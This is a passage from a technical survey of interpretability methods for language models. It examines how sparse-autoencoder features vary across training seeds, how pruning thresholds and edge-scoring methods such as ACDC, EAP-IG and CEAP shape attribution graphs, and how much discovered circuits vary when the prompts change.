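| Features in the dictionary | Shared between two seeds | Of these, copies of single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

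Two runs with different random seeds shared about 30 per cent of their features in the smallest dictionary, but only about 2 per cent in the largest. Making the dictionary 32 times as large added about 12,000 reproducible features, fewer than the 20,480 neurons the layer already has (counting positive and negative activations separately). Most of the shared features in the smaller dictionaries were neurons, which an analyst could have used without training a dictionary.

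Features that didn't copy a neuron often stayed close to their random starting vectors. In TopK transcoders with 262,000 features, the encoder vector of a typical feature of this kind had a similarity of 0.48 with its starting vector. For neuron copies the similarity was near zero, so training had completely changed their direction. Many of the features that didn't copy a neuron therefore partly reflect the random seed. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most of the features still in use had moved far from their starting vectors.

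### Features close to the cutoff

None of these tests compared circuits. A graph has edges as well as nodes, so two runs with few matching features might still describe similar influences. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Karl Li (2026) measured how much of a graph carries over from one seed to another. The amount depends largely on how a TopK SAE selects its active features.

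A TopK SAE scores every feature, keeps the $k$ highest positive scores as activations, and sets all other activations to zero. The lowest score it keeps is the cutoff. The SAE applies this cutoff at every token, before an analyst prunes any graph. A feature's margin is how far its score would have to move for the feature to enter or leave the selection, counted as positive for selected features and negative for the rest.

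In this invented example with $k = 2$, an analyst switches off a feature in the previous layer, which changes the scores of three later features:

| Feature | Score | Margin | Activation | Change in score | New activation | Activation predicted by an ordinary graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.1 | 0.1 | 3.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| C | 3.0 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | 3.1 | 0 |
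| D | 1.0 | −2.1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Tiny changes in score make B inactive and C active, and each activation changes by 3.1. D's score changes the most, but D stays inactive. An attribution graph contains only the features that were active before the intervention, so its edges predict a slight fall in B and give no prediction for C.

In five pairs of public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, switching off one feature changed which features the next layer selected in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the total squared change in activation. Reducing a feature by only a tenth changed the selection in about 20 to 25 per cent of cases.

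Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to the scores of all features and then selects the top $k$ again. In the main Pythia-70M pair, this cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

The effect is much weaker in a ReLU SAE, which keeps every positive score. A feature whose score crosses zero switches on gradually, for example from 0 to 0.1. In the ReLU pair that Li tested, features that switched on or off accounted for only about 5 per cent of the change.

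The jumps may also be poor evidence about the model. Li wrote the predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and checked how well they predicted the change in its preference for the correct verb in subject-verb agreement. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the ordinary graph. Predicting no change gave 0.237, so the margin graph did worse than this baseline at predicting behaviour, despite being far better at predicting features. The features that enter and leave write a combined change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the one that occurs in the model. The SAE's reconstruction error changes at the same time and cancels the excess, but the test held that error fixed. Much of the switching therefore seems to take place in the dictionary rather than the model. However, Li tested only one task and one pair of SAEs.

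### Carrying a graph from one seed to another

For the seed test, Li trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, using six seeds. The aim was to reconstruct the graph from one run using only the features of another. The score is

$$s = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{true edge} - \text{reconstructed edge})^2}{\sum (\text{true edge})^2}$$

If a graph has two edges of strengths 3 and 4, and the reconstruction gives 3 and 2, the score is 1 − 4/25 = 0.84. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and setting every edge to zero scores 0.

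Li compared two ways of translating between runs. One-to-one matching gives each feature at most one partner, while the other method writes each feature as a weighted sum of a few features from the other run. An edge depends on the decoder vector of the earlier feature and the encoder vector of the later one, so a method that can rewrite both vectors can also rewrite the edge.

| Part of the first run's graph | Translation | Score |
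|---|---|---|
| All features, active or not | one-to-one matching | 0.22 |
| All features, active or not | sums of a few features | 0.57 |
| Active features only, using all features of the second run | sums of a few features | 0.85 |
| Active features only, using only active features of the second run | sums of a few features | 0.47 |

The rise from 0.22 to 0.57 suggests that the two dictionaries contain much of the same information, split differently into features. Only a fifth of the decoder vectors could be written with a single feature from the other run. A researcher who matched features one to one, as Paulo and Belrose did, would greatly underestimate how much the graphs have in common.

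The fall from 0.85 to 0.47 is more worrying, because an analyst normally sees only active features. Suppose a "Texas" feature in the first run corresponds to equal parts of B and C in the earlier table. Before the intervention, C's score of 3.0 is just below the cutoff of 3.1, so C is inactive and has no node, and half of "Texas" is missing from the second graph. Li recovered 73 per cent of the loss by putting back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff. Putting back a random tenth recovered 11 per cent, about as much as expected from the number of features added.

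Two further runs used the same seed but a different order of training data. Restricting their graphs to active features lowered the score by almost as much (0.34 instead of 0.38), so fixing the seed wouldn't prevent this loss.

We can't tell from a score of 0.47 whether two analysts would reach different conclusions because, like the Jaccard index, it doesn't account for which edges an explanation depends on. Pythia-70M also has only six layers, and Li tested neither transcoders nor dictionaries with a separate threshold for each feature. The missing experiment is to retrain a dictionary several times, build the graph for the same prompt each time, and check whether the explanation changes. The two-step account of the Dallas prompt has already held up across different models and units, so a new seed probably wouldn't overturn it, but most published circuits haven't been checked even that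 much.

### Random baselines

If features vary so much between runs, their good scores on standard tests need explaining. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three versions in which training could not fully choose the features:

- the decoder vectors stayed at their random starting values;
- the decoder vectors could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values (the version mentioned earlier);
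- the encoder vectors stayed at their random starting values.

On Gemma 2 2B, these baselines came close to the fully trained SAEs:

| Test | Baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognising a property from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The second baseline is less random than it sounds, because a vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its start can still have a learned component of 0.6 at right angles to it (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). But the results are good evidence that these tests can't distinguish a dictionary that has found the model's features from one whose features merely work well enough. Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using artificial data with 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of four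 SAE types explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them common ones.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained SAEs on versions of Pythia with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. In the larger models, automatic descriptions of the features scored about as well as those for the trained model. When they fed in fresh noise for every token, the scores fell to near chance. The descriptions plausibly score well without training because even a random network processes the same word in a similar way each time, so an SAE can still find a feature for that word. However, the random models' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, and unlike the trained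 model's features, they didn't become more abstract in later layers.

Retraining from another seed does detect this failure. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though the automatic descriptions could still score highly. Retraining would also detect the first of the frozen baselines, because two sets of random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have almost no close matches.

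Agreement between runs is worth checking, but it can't show by itself that a feature is real. Two runs share their training objective and usually their data, so both can contain the same error. For example, the overly strict limit on active features that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied would push every run to mix separate concepts, and an analyst could mistake the runs' agreement for confirmation. Absorption could recur across runs and mislead an analyst in the same way.

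Disagreement between runs does not show that a feature is false. Song and colleagues built artificial data from 80 concepts and gave each SAE 160 features. The dictionaries recovered the true concepts with an average similarity of 0.95, but their similarity to one another was only 0.77 because the spare features differed from run to run. Conversely, a direction that appears in every run may play no part in the behaviour under study, and only an intervention on the original model can settle whether it does.

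## Pruning thresholds

After an analyst chooses the units and scores the edges, the graph is usually far too large to read, so the analyst must delete the weakest parts. Every rule for doing this has at least one adjustable number, the pruning threshold. In studies of brain networks, changing the threshold could reverse a finding. Circuit researchers mainly use three rules: a cutoff on each edge's effect, a fixed number of edges, or a share of the total influence.

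### A cutoff on each edge

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC. The analyst supplies clean prompts, corrupted prompts and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

1. take the next unit, starting with the output, and one edge that leads into it;
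2. replace what that edge carries with its value from the corrupted prompt;
3. measure how much further the circuit's predictions move from the full model's;
4. delete the edge for good if the increase is below τ, and otherwise restore it.

The distance in step 3 is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. If $G$ is the full model and $H$ is what remains of the graph so far, ACDC deletes the edge from $w$ to $v$ when

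$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{w \to v\}\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small on the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total. With τ at 0.01, a hundred deletions that each move the predictions by 0.009 would move them by 0.9 in total. The order of deletion can also matter. If two edges carry the same information and either is enough, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order affected their results.

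The threshold can also determine which kinds of unit appear in the circuit. In the two-name task, some heads work against the correct name. Conmy and colleagues recovered these heads only at very small values of τ, and never when they measured damage by the correct name's lead over the other name. An analyst using a larger τ would have concluded that every head in the circuit helps with the task.

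The recovered circuit isn't always sensitive to the threshold. In two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly at any τ above zero, provided that it replaced activations with zeros. This is probably because irrelevant edges in such models have no effect. Trained language models rarely have such a clear gap between the effects of relevant and irrelevant edges.

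### A fixed number of edges, or a fixed loss

A simpler rule ranks the edges or units by score and keeps a fixed number or share of them, as Li and Subramani did with the top 10 per cent. This makes circuits easy to compare because they are all the same size. But it keeps the same number whether a behaviour depends on ten edges or a thousand. It can also keep edges that connect to nothing. One remedy is to start from the output and add only the top-ranked edges that lead into units already in the circuit.

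In Li and Subramani's study, neuron circuits looked much less specific to their tasks when they included 30 per cent of neurons instead of 10 per cent.

An analyst can instead fix how much performance the circuit may lose and let its size vary. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, selects the smallest circuit whose accuracy is within 0.05 of the full graph's. Accuracy typically stayed flat over many rounds of cutting and then fell sharply, sometimes after a single cut. On the flat stretch, circuits of very different sizes perform equally well, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one of them, and choosing the smallest is a convention.

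A pruned circuit may still contain spare edges. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of the edges in 19 small circuits and found that eight circuits still had edges that could be removed. All 19 came from models that had undergone extra training to concentrate a behaviour in few edges. Testing every subset was infeasible for the matching circuits in models without that training.

### Cumulative influence

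Attribution graphs need a different rule, because a unit can matter a great deal without a strong direct edge to the output. Ameisen and colleagues rank units by their influence along all paths. As for the replacement score, they rescale the sizes of the edges into each unit to sum to 1. Let $A$ be the resulting table, in which the entry in row $j$ and column $i$ is the share of unit $j$'s input that comes from unit $i$. Multiplying $A$ by itself gives influence over two steps, a third multiplication gives three steps, and so on. The total over paths of every length is

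$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A unit's influence is its entry in $B$ for the output token. If the graph has several candidate outputs, the analyst weights each one by its probability.

In a simplified Dallas graph with invented numbers, the output receives 0.2 of its input from "Dallas", 0.5 from "Texas" and 0.3 from "capital". "Texas" receives 0.8 of its input from "Dallas" and 0.2 from an error node.

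| Unit | Direct | Through "Texas" | Influence | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Texas | 0.5 | | 0.5 | 33% |
| capital | 0.3 | | 0.3 | 20% |
| Error node | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.1 | 7% |

"Dallas" has the weakest direct edge of the three named units but the most influence. To prune the graph, the analyst goes down the list, keeping units until their shares add up to a chosen percentage. An 80 per cent threshold keeps "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital" and removes the error node.

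The analyst then scores each edge by multiplying its rescaled strength by the influence of the unit it leads into, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up a second percentage of the total score.

The usual pruning thresholds are 80 per cent for nodes and 98 per cent for edges, which are also the defaults in Hanna and colleagues' public software. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, these thresholds typically cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues call the choice arbitrary and say they made it by hand to balance keeping important paths against readability.

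Ranking features by influence has some causal support. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than its activation did. But the method treats suppressing and exciting edges alike, so two strong paths would both rank highly even if they cancelled each other out.

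An 80 per cent threshold can be applied in two ways. The software from Hanna and colleagues adds nodes until the running total reaches 80 per cent. The published pseudocode from Ameisen and colleagues keeps only nodes whose running total is at or below 80 per cent, so it leaves out the node that crosses the line. In the Dallas example, the pseudocode would drop "capital", because adding it raises the total from 73 to 93 per cent. One node rarely matters in a graph with hundreds, but in a small graph it could be a whole step of the explanation.

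### What happens when a unit splits

All these rules judge units or edges one at a time, so their results depend on how the dictionary divides the model's activations. Suppose five units have influence shares of .40, .30, .15, .10 and .05. An 80 per cent threshold keeps the first three, which add up to .85. Now suppose a larger dictionary splits the second unit into six units of .05 each, while the model stays the same.

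The new order is .40, .15, .10 and then seven units tied at .05. The first three add up to .65, so the rule adds three of the seven tied units to reach .80. The .10 unit, which the analyst previously discarded, now enters the graph. The second-largest cause, worth .30, is represented by only two or three fragments worth .05 each. There are 35 ways to choose the three tied units, so the graph also depends on how the software sorts ties.

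The other rules fail differently:

| Rule | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Keep units above .12 | .40, .30, .15 | .40, .15 |
| Keep the three largest | .40, .30, .15 | .40, .15, .10 |
| Keep 80 per cent of influence | .40, .30, .15 | .40, .15, .10 and any three of seven at .05 |

Pruning by cumulative influence works best here because it keeps at least part of the split cause, while the other two rules remove it completely.

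A dictionary can also repeat a unit, which has the opposite effect. Per-layer transcoders often represent one concept with a chain of features in successive layers. Suppose the Dallas graph has three "Texas" units in a row, each passing everything to the next, so that each has an influence of 0.5. The total influence rises from 1.5 to 2.5, and the shares become 24 per cent for "Dallas", 20 per cent for each "Texas" unit and 12 per cent for "capital". "Dallas" and the three "Texas" units now reach 84 per cent, so "capital" drops out of the graph although its contribution to the output hasn't changed.

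Grouping related features before pruning would prevent both problems. In the Dallas analysis, Lindsey and colleagues pruned first because nobody can sort thousands of features by hand. It is unknown how often splitting pushes an important cause below the threshold in real graphs.

The same threshold can also have different effects within one model. FLUX.1 processes image and text content in two separate streams, and each of Mazur and colleagues' attribution graphs for it explains a single target feature from one stream. They applied an 80 per cent threshold to these graphs but ranked each stream's nodes separately, because a joint ranking could have deleted whole layers of one stream.

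| Median per graph | Image targets | Text targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes before pruning | 900 | 1,010 |
| Nodes after pruning | 310 | 493 |
| Edges before pruning | 272,805 | 421,750 |
| Edges after pruning | 16,297 | 61,240 |

About a third of the nodes remained after pruning for image targets and about half for text targets. Mazur and colleagues explain that influence in the image stream is concentrated in fewer features, so the running total reaches 80 per cent sooner. This concentration could come from the model, but the dictionaries may also contribute, because the researchers trained the image transcoders with a sparsity penalty six times as strong, which favours fewer active features. A smaller pruned graph is therefore weak evidence that the model's computation is simpler.

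### A core that survives many settings

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, proposes to keep what many thresholds agree on. The method builds one attribution graph and prunes it under several combinations of node and edge settings. Each edge then gets a stability score, the share of settings that keep it:

$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of settings that keep edge } e}{\text{number of settings}}$$

Edges with a score of 1 form the core. Edges with middling scores but strong influence may be alternative routes, and Parekh recommends reporting them separately. Weak edges with low scores count as noise. The extra pruning takes almost no time because the slow step, building the graph, happens only once.

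Parekh pruned the graph for a single prompt under three settings. The Jaccard index between pairs of the resulting graphs averaged only 0.13 for edges and 0.34 for nodes, so an analyst who changed the threshold would draw quite a different diagram from the same graph. Graphs with low overlap can still be consistent, though. Here each smaller graph lay entirely inside the larger ones, so the three differed only in how much detail they showed.

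In the results below, influence retained is the influence that still reaches the output through the remaining edges, divided by the influence in the full graph.

| Settings (nodes / edges) | Edges kept | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 95% | 625 | 0.78 |
| 80% / 98% | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| 90% / 99% | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Core of all three | 625 | 0.78 |

The core is the graph from the tightest setting, so an analyst could have produced it by pruning once at 60 and 95 per cent. Several of the reported advantages follow from this. The core is about 40 times smaller than the union (all edges that at least one setting keeps), but this only compares the tightest setting with the loosest. Because the core is also the weakest single setting, it automatically passes Parekh's check that it should retain at least as much influence as that setting.

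A core is informative only if looser settings sometimes drop edges that tighter ones keep. This can happen because the edge rule is applied to the nodes that remain. Keeping more nodes adds edges that count toward the same 95 per cent, so an edge that was kept before may now be dropped. When Parekh used a grid of 25 settings on the same graph, the core shrank to 180 edges, even though the grid included the setting that had kept 625. Another set of three thresholds gave a core of 887 edges. The core therefore depends on which family of settings the analyst chooses.

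Requiring an edge to survive every setting is itself a threshold:

| Share of the 25 settings that must keep an edge | Edges | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8,178 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1,588 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 180 | 0.72 |

Parekh found that the core of 625 edges retained 0.78 of the influence, compared with 0.73 for the 625 most influential edges from the union. But pruning once at the tightest setting also retains 0.78, so this result doesn't show that agreement between settings adds anything. Parekh also reports that, averaged over 20 prompts, the core can retain slightly less influence than a single middle setting. Retained influence describes how influence flows through the attribution graph, which itself describes a stand-in for the model, so it is not a causal measure.

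To gather causal evidence, Parekh ran a patching test on 20 short prompts about capitals, arithmetic and trivia. The test divides the residual stream into slots, one for each layer and token position. Parekh set a random half of the slots to zero, restored some of them from a clean run, and measured how far the correct token's score recovered. Parekh restored either the slots of the core's nodes, random slots, or slots outside the core with a similar mix of layers and positions. A second version used activations from another prompt instead of zeros.

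| | Corrupted with zeros | Corrupted from another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery, core slots | 19.4 | 7.3 |
| Recovery, random slots | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Recovery, similar slots outside the core | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Core beat random | 18 of 20 prompts | 12 of 20 |
| Core beat similar slots | 17 of 20 prompts | 13 of 20 |

The first version gives strong evidence that the core's locations matter (*p* = 0.0004 against random slots). The second is more realistic, because a model never produces a residual stream of zeros, but in that version neither win count could be distinguished from chance.

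Both versions restore everything at a given layer and position, including information unrelated to the core's features, so they test where the core is but don't test which edges it contains. They also don't compare the core with a circuit from one ordinary threshold, which an analyst would need before switching methods.

### One threshold, a sweep or a core

A single threshold produces a readable diagram that others can reproduce, as long as the analyst states the rule and its settings. But it doesn't show when a slightly different setting would lead to a different conclusion.

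A sweep repeats the analysis at many settings. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use one to compare methods for finding circuits, so that no single threshold decides which method wins. They extract circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and measure the faithfulness $f$ of each. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

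$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

CPR is higher for circuits that do the task well, while CMD measures how far their behavior is from the full model's. The difference matters because a circuit can do the task better than the model by leaving out parts that work against the right answer. If faithfulness is 1.2 over half the range of circuit sizes and 0.8 over the other half, CPR is 1.0, which looks like a perfect match, but CMD is 0.2. A CMD of zero would mean a match at every size.

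These scores barely reflect how well a method finds circuits small enough to read. Circuits with up to 1 per cent of the edges cover only a hundredth of the range of circuit sizes, so they add about 0.01 to a CPR near 1. Mueller and colleagues designed the scores for ranking methods, but an analyst explaining one behaviour needs a sweep to find the range of settings over which the explanation holds.

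For the Dallas prompt, that would mean checking at each setting whether the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin" is still there. Stability scores for single edges can't replace this check, because two edges that each survive seven of nine settings might appear together in only five.

Relying on a stable core is more cautious than relying on a single threshold, because an edge that survives many settings is less likely to be an accident of one of them. The evidence is better when researchers also run the core by itself. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using ACDC to extract circuits repeatedly for a copying task. They varied the set of input tokens instead of the threshold. In all but the smallest of five Pythia models, the edges found with most of the token sets recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

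But keeping only what every setting agrees on can also remove something important. In Parekh's experiment with three settings, about 6,200 edges outside the core carried 45 per cent of the influence. The split unit from the earlier example, a cause worth .30, could disappear from the core entirely. If each setting happened to keep a different three of the seven tied units, none of the seven would be in every graph, and the core would contain only the .40, .15 and .10 units. A sweep over thresholds wouldn't reveal the cause's true size either, because it would still appear as six weak units at every setting.

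## Changing the data and the scoring method

Li and Subramani found that each task had its own circuit when they used neurons as the basic units, but not when they used whole components. Changing the prompts or the method of scoring edges can also change a circuit, so to judge how large the effect of the units is, we need to know how much circuits change when the units stay the same.

### A circuit as an estimate

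Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as a statistical procedure. The analyst estimates the average effect of every edge over a sample of prompts, then selects edges on the strength of those estimates. With $n$ prompts, the estimate for edge $e$ is

$$\hat{\mu}_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[M(x_i) - M(x_i;\; e \leftarrow x_i')\big]$$

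Here $M(x_i)$ measures the model's behaviour on the clean prompt, for example how much higher it scores the correct name than the wrong one. The second term is the same measure when edge $e$ carries its value from the corrupted prompt $x_i'$. This is exact patching, which needs a separate run for every edge on every prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when each head's three inputs count separately, so 100 prompts would take over three million runs.

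Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids these runs by using the gradient estimate, change times slope. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score all the edges, but the scores are less accurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that EAP scores explained only 27 per cent of the variation in exact scores and were about twice as large. According to *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, EAP-IG, the version with averaged slopes, finds more faithful circuits than EAP on many tasks, but exact patching sometimes still beats both.

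Even the exact effects differ from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues found that an edge's effect in GPT-2 small had a standard deviation of about half its mean. EAP scores varied even more relative to their mean.

Using more prompts should make circuits more stable. If the standard deviation of an edge's effect is half its mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 5 per cent of the mean. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits in image models became steadily more stable as the dataset grew. But small errors can still change which edges are selected. If the cutoff is 1.00 and two edges have true effects of 1.02 and 0.98, an error of 5 per cent can easily reverse which one is kept. When many edges are close to the cutoff, two samples of prompts can give quite different circuits even though no estimate has changed much.

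### How far the circuit moves

Méloux and colleagues applied EAP-IG to three tasks: the two-name sentences (IOI), choosing a later year (greater-than), and subject-verb agreement. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, and varied the prompts in three ways. One was bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. Error here is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions.

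| | Bootstrap | New dataset | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of model and task | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Mean overlap (Jaccard index of edges) | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Mean overlap, same five combinations | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Mean error, same five combinations | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Bootstrapping is meant to imitate drawing a new sample, so it is odd that it gives the least stable circuits. On IOI, the Llama circuits had errors of 0.66 and 0.69 with bootstrapped data but only 0.15 and 0.22 with newly generated data. The original dataset probably differs from the generated ones in some other way, such as its size or wording, so the 0.56 figure may partly reflect those particular datasets rather than sampling in general.

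The researchers also kept the data fixed and changed the method. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they tried seven settings per task, varying the scoring method, how it combined scores, and what replaced the original activations. They compared each circuit with the median circuit for its task. Three of the 21 overlaps were below 0.10:

| Task | Setting | Edges | Shared edges / edges in either circuit | Overlap | Error |
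|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | EAP-IG, median of scores instead of sum | 10 | 3/35 | 0.086 | 0.20 |
| Greater-than | EAP-IG, blending activations instead of inputs | 17 | 4/41 | 0.098 | 0.20 |
| IOI | slopes from the clean and corrupted runs only | 9 | 1/14 | 0.071 | 0.69 |

The IOI result is weak evidence of instability. All seven circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and errors of 0.69 or more, so none of them explained the model's behaviour, and there is no particular reason to expect failed circuits to agree.

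The greater-than circuits had a lower error, 0.20, in all five settings that replaced activations with values from the corrupted prompt. Their KL divergence was also the same to two digits, even though some of the circuits shared few edges. The circuits may be equally good explanations, or they may be so small that they hardly affect the output, which would then come mostly from the corrupted activations outside the circuit. Measuring the error of an empty circuit would distinguish these possibilities.

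Failed circuits can also be similar to one another. On subject-verb agreement, the seven circuits had errors of 0.73 to 0.76, yet each overlapped with the median circuit by at least 0.53.

The results for GPT-2 small are more reassuring. On IOI, the errors were 0.10 to 0.14, and three of the four settings that blended inputs produced the same 20 edges. When Méloux and colleagues varied the data and several parts of the method together, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of 330 circuits, so the choices mostly changed which edges were selected from a small pool.

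### Reporting the variation

Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers resample their data 100 times and look for a mean overlap above 0.8. They offer these numbers as a guideline, not a strict test.

Their own results give good reasons for caution. Under bootstrapping, only one of the eight combinations passed, subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, with an overlap of 1.00. Its circuit usually had a single edge. The method requires a path from input to output, so that edge presumably connects the two directly and bypasses every attention head and MLP block. The Llama-3.2-1B circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.80 across new datasets but an error of 0.77. An analyst who reported only the overlap would present both results as stable findings.

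Resampling is still worth doing, partly because it provides a baseline for other comparisons. When Bayat Makou and colleagues changed how common the input tokens were, the circuits differed, but repeated runs with equally common tokens differed almost as much. The largest gap in overlap was 0.032. Without the repeated runs, they could easily have attributed most of the difference to token frequency.

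### Three kinds of variation

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that researchers have treated three different problems as one. Circuits change when the analyst draws new prompts of the same form. They also change when the prompts are reworded. Finally, a circuit that is faithful on average can score very poorly on individual prompts.

To reduce the variation between samples, they changed the estimator. EAP-IG gives every blend of the two prompts equal weight, even if the edge's activation hardly changes there. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), weights each slope by how much the activation changes at that step:

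$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a_K - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} s_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} s_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the activation at blend $k$ and $s_k$ is the slope there. In this invented example, two edges make separate contributions that add up in the output:

| | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in activation at each step | 1, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Slope at each step | 1, 0, 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
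| True effect | 2 | 3 |
| EAP-IG | 5 × ⅔ ≈ 3.3 | 9 × ⅓ = 3 |
| CEAP | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

EAP-IG ranks A above B because it doesn't account for most of A's change happening where the slope is zero. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when their contributions add up, and that EAP-IG does not always do so. Contributions in a real network also interact, so the proof doesn't guarantee that CEAP will find a better circuit.

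They then tested both methods on four GPT-2 and Pythia models, using four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, but were not consistently more faithful. Some of the instability therefore comes from the scoring method rather than the model, although removing it doesn't necessarily improve the explanation.

Changes in wording are harder to deal with. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. This may not conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrasing, because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets and didn't paraphrase this task.

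In one case, Wu and colleagues ran a prompt beginning "The teachers the parent" through the circuit found for "The senators like to watch television shows and". The preference for the correct verb form was 0.12 in the full model and −0.22 with the circuit. They say the circuit pushed the model the wrong way. But activations outside the circuit came from a corrupted prompt that favours the other form, so a circuit that did nothing could also give a negative score. The result is better evidence that the circuit failed to transfer than that it pushed the model the wrong way.

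Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in endless ways. Training with sparse weights didn't solve this problem. In the sparse models from Gao and colleagues, circuits for different quotation-mark templates had an overlap of 0.31, compared with 0.37 in an ordinary model of similar ability.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about rewording in *Beyond Patching*. They average gradients over several paraphrases of each prompt and look for directions that recur across prompts, without using corrupted prompts. On twelve tasks in two small models, their rankings roughly matched or beat those of the EAP methods. However, if different templates use different circuits, averaging over them would hide this.

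The third kind of variation, between individual prompts, seems largely harmless. Faithfulness divides the circuit's change in behaviour, from corrupted to clean prompt, by the full model's, so a tiny change in the full model turns a small mistake into an extreme score:

| | Change in full model | Change in circuit | Gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
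| Prompt 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 5 |

The circuit is closer to the model on prompt 2 but scores far worse there. Wu and colleagues found this pattern across their tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing, which gives 0.65/0.81, or about 0.80, in this example.

### Several mechanisms in one dataset

Some of the variation between prompts may reflect real differences in how the model does the task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) argue that a model can use several mechanisms for one task, and that averaging scores over the dataset merges them into a single circuit.

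They demonstrated the merging by mixing two tasks in equal parts. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a given box. These are the faithfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 5 per cent of the edges in each circuit:

| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
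| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| The mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

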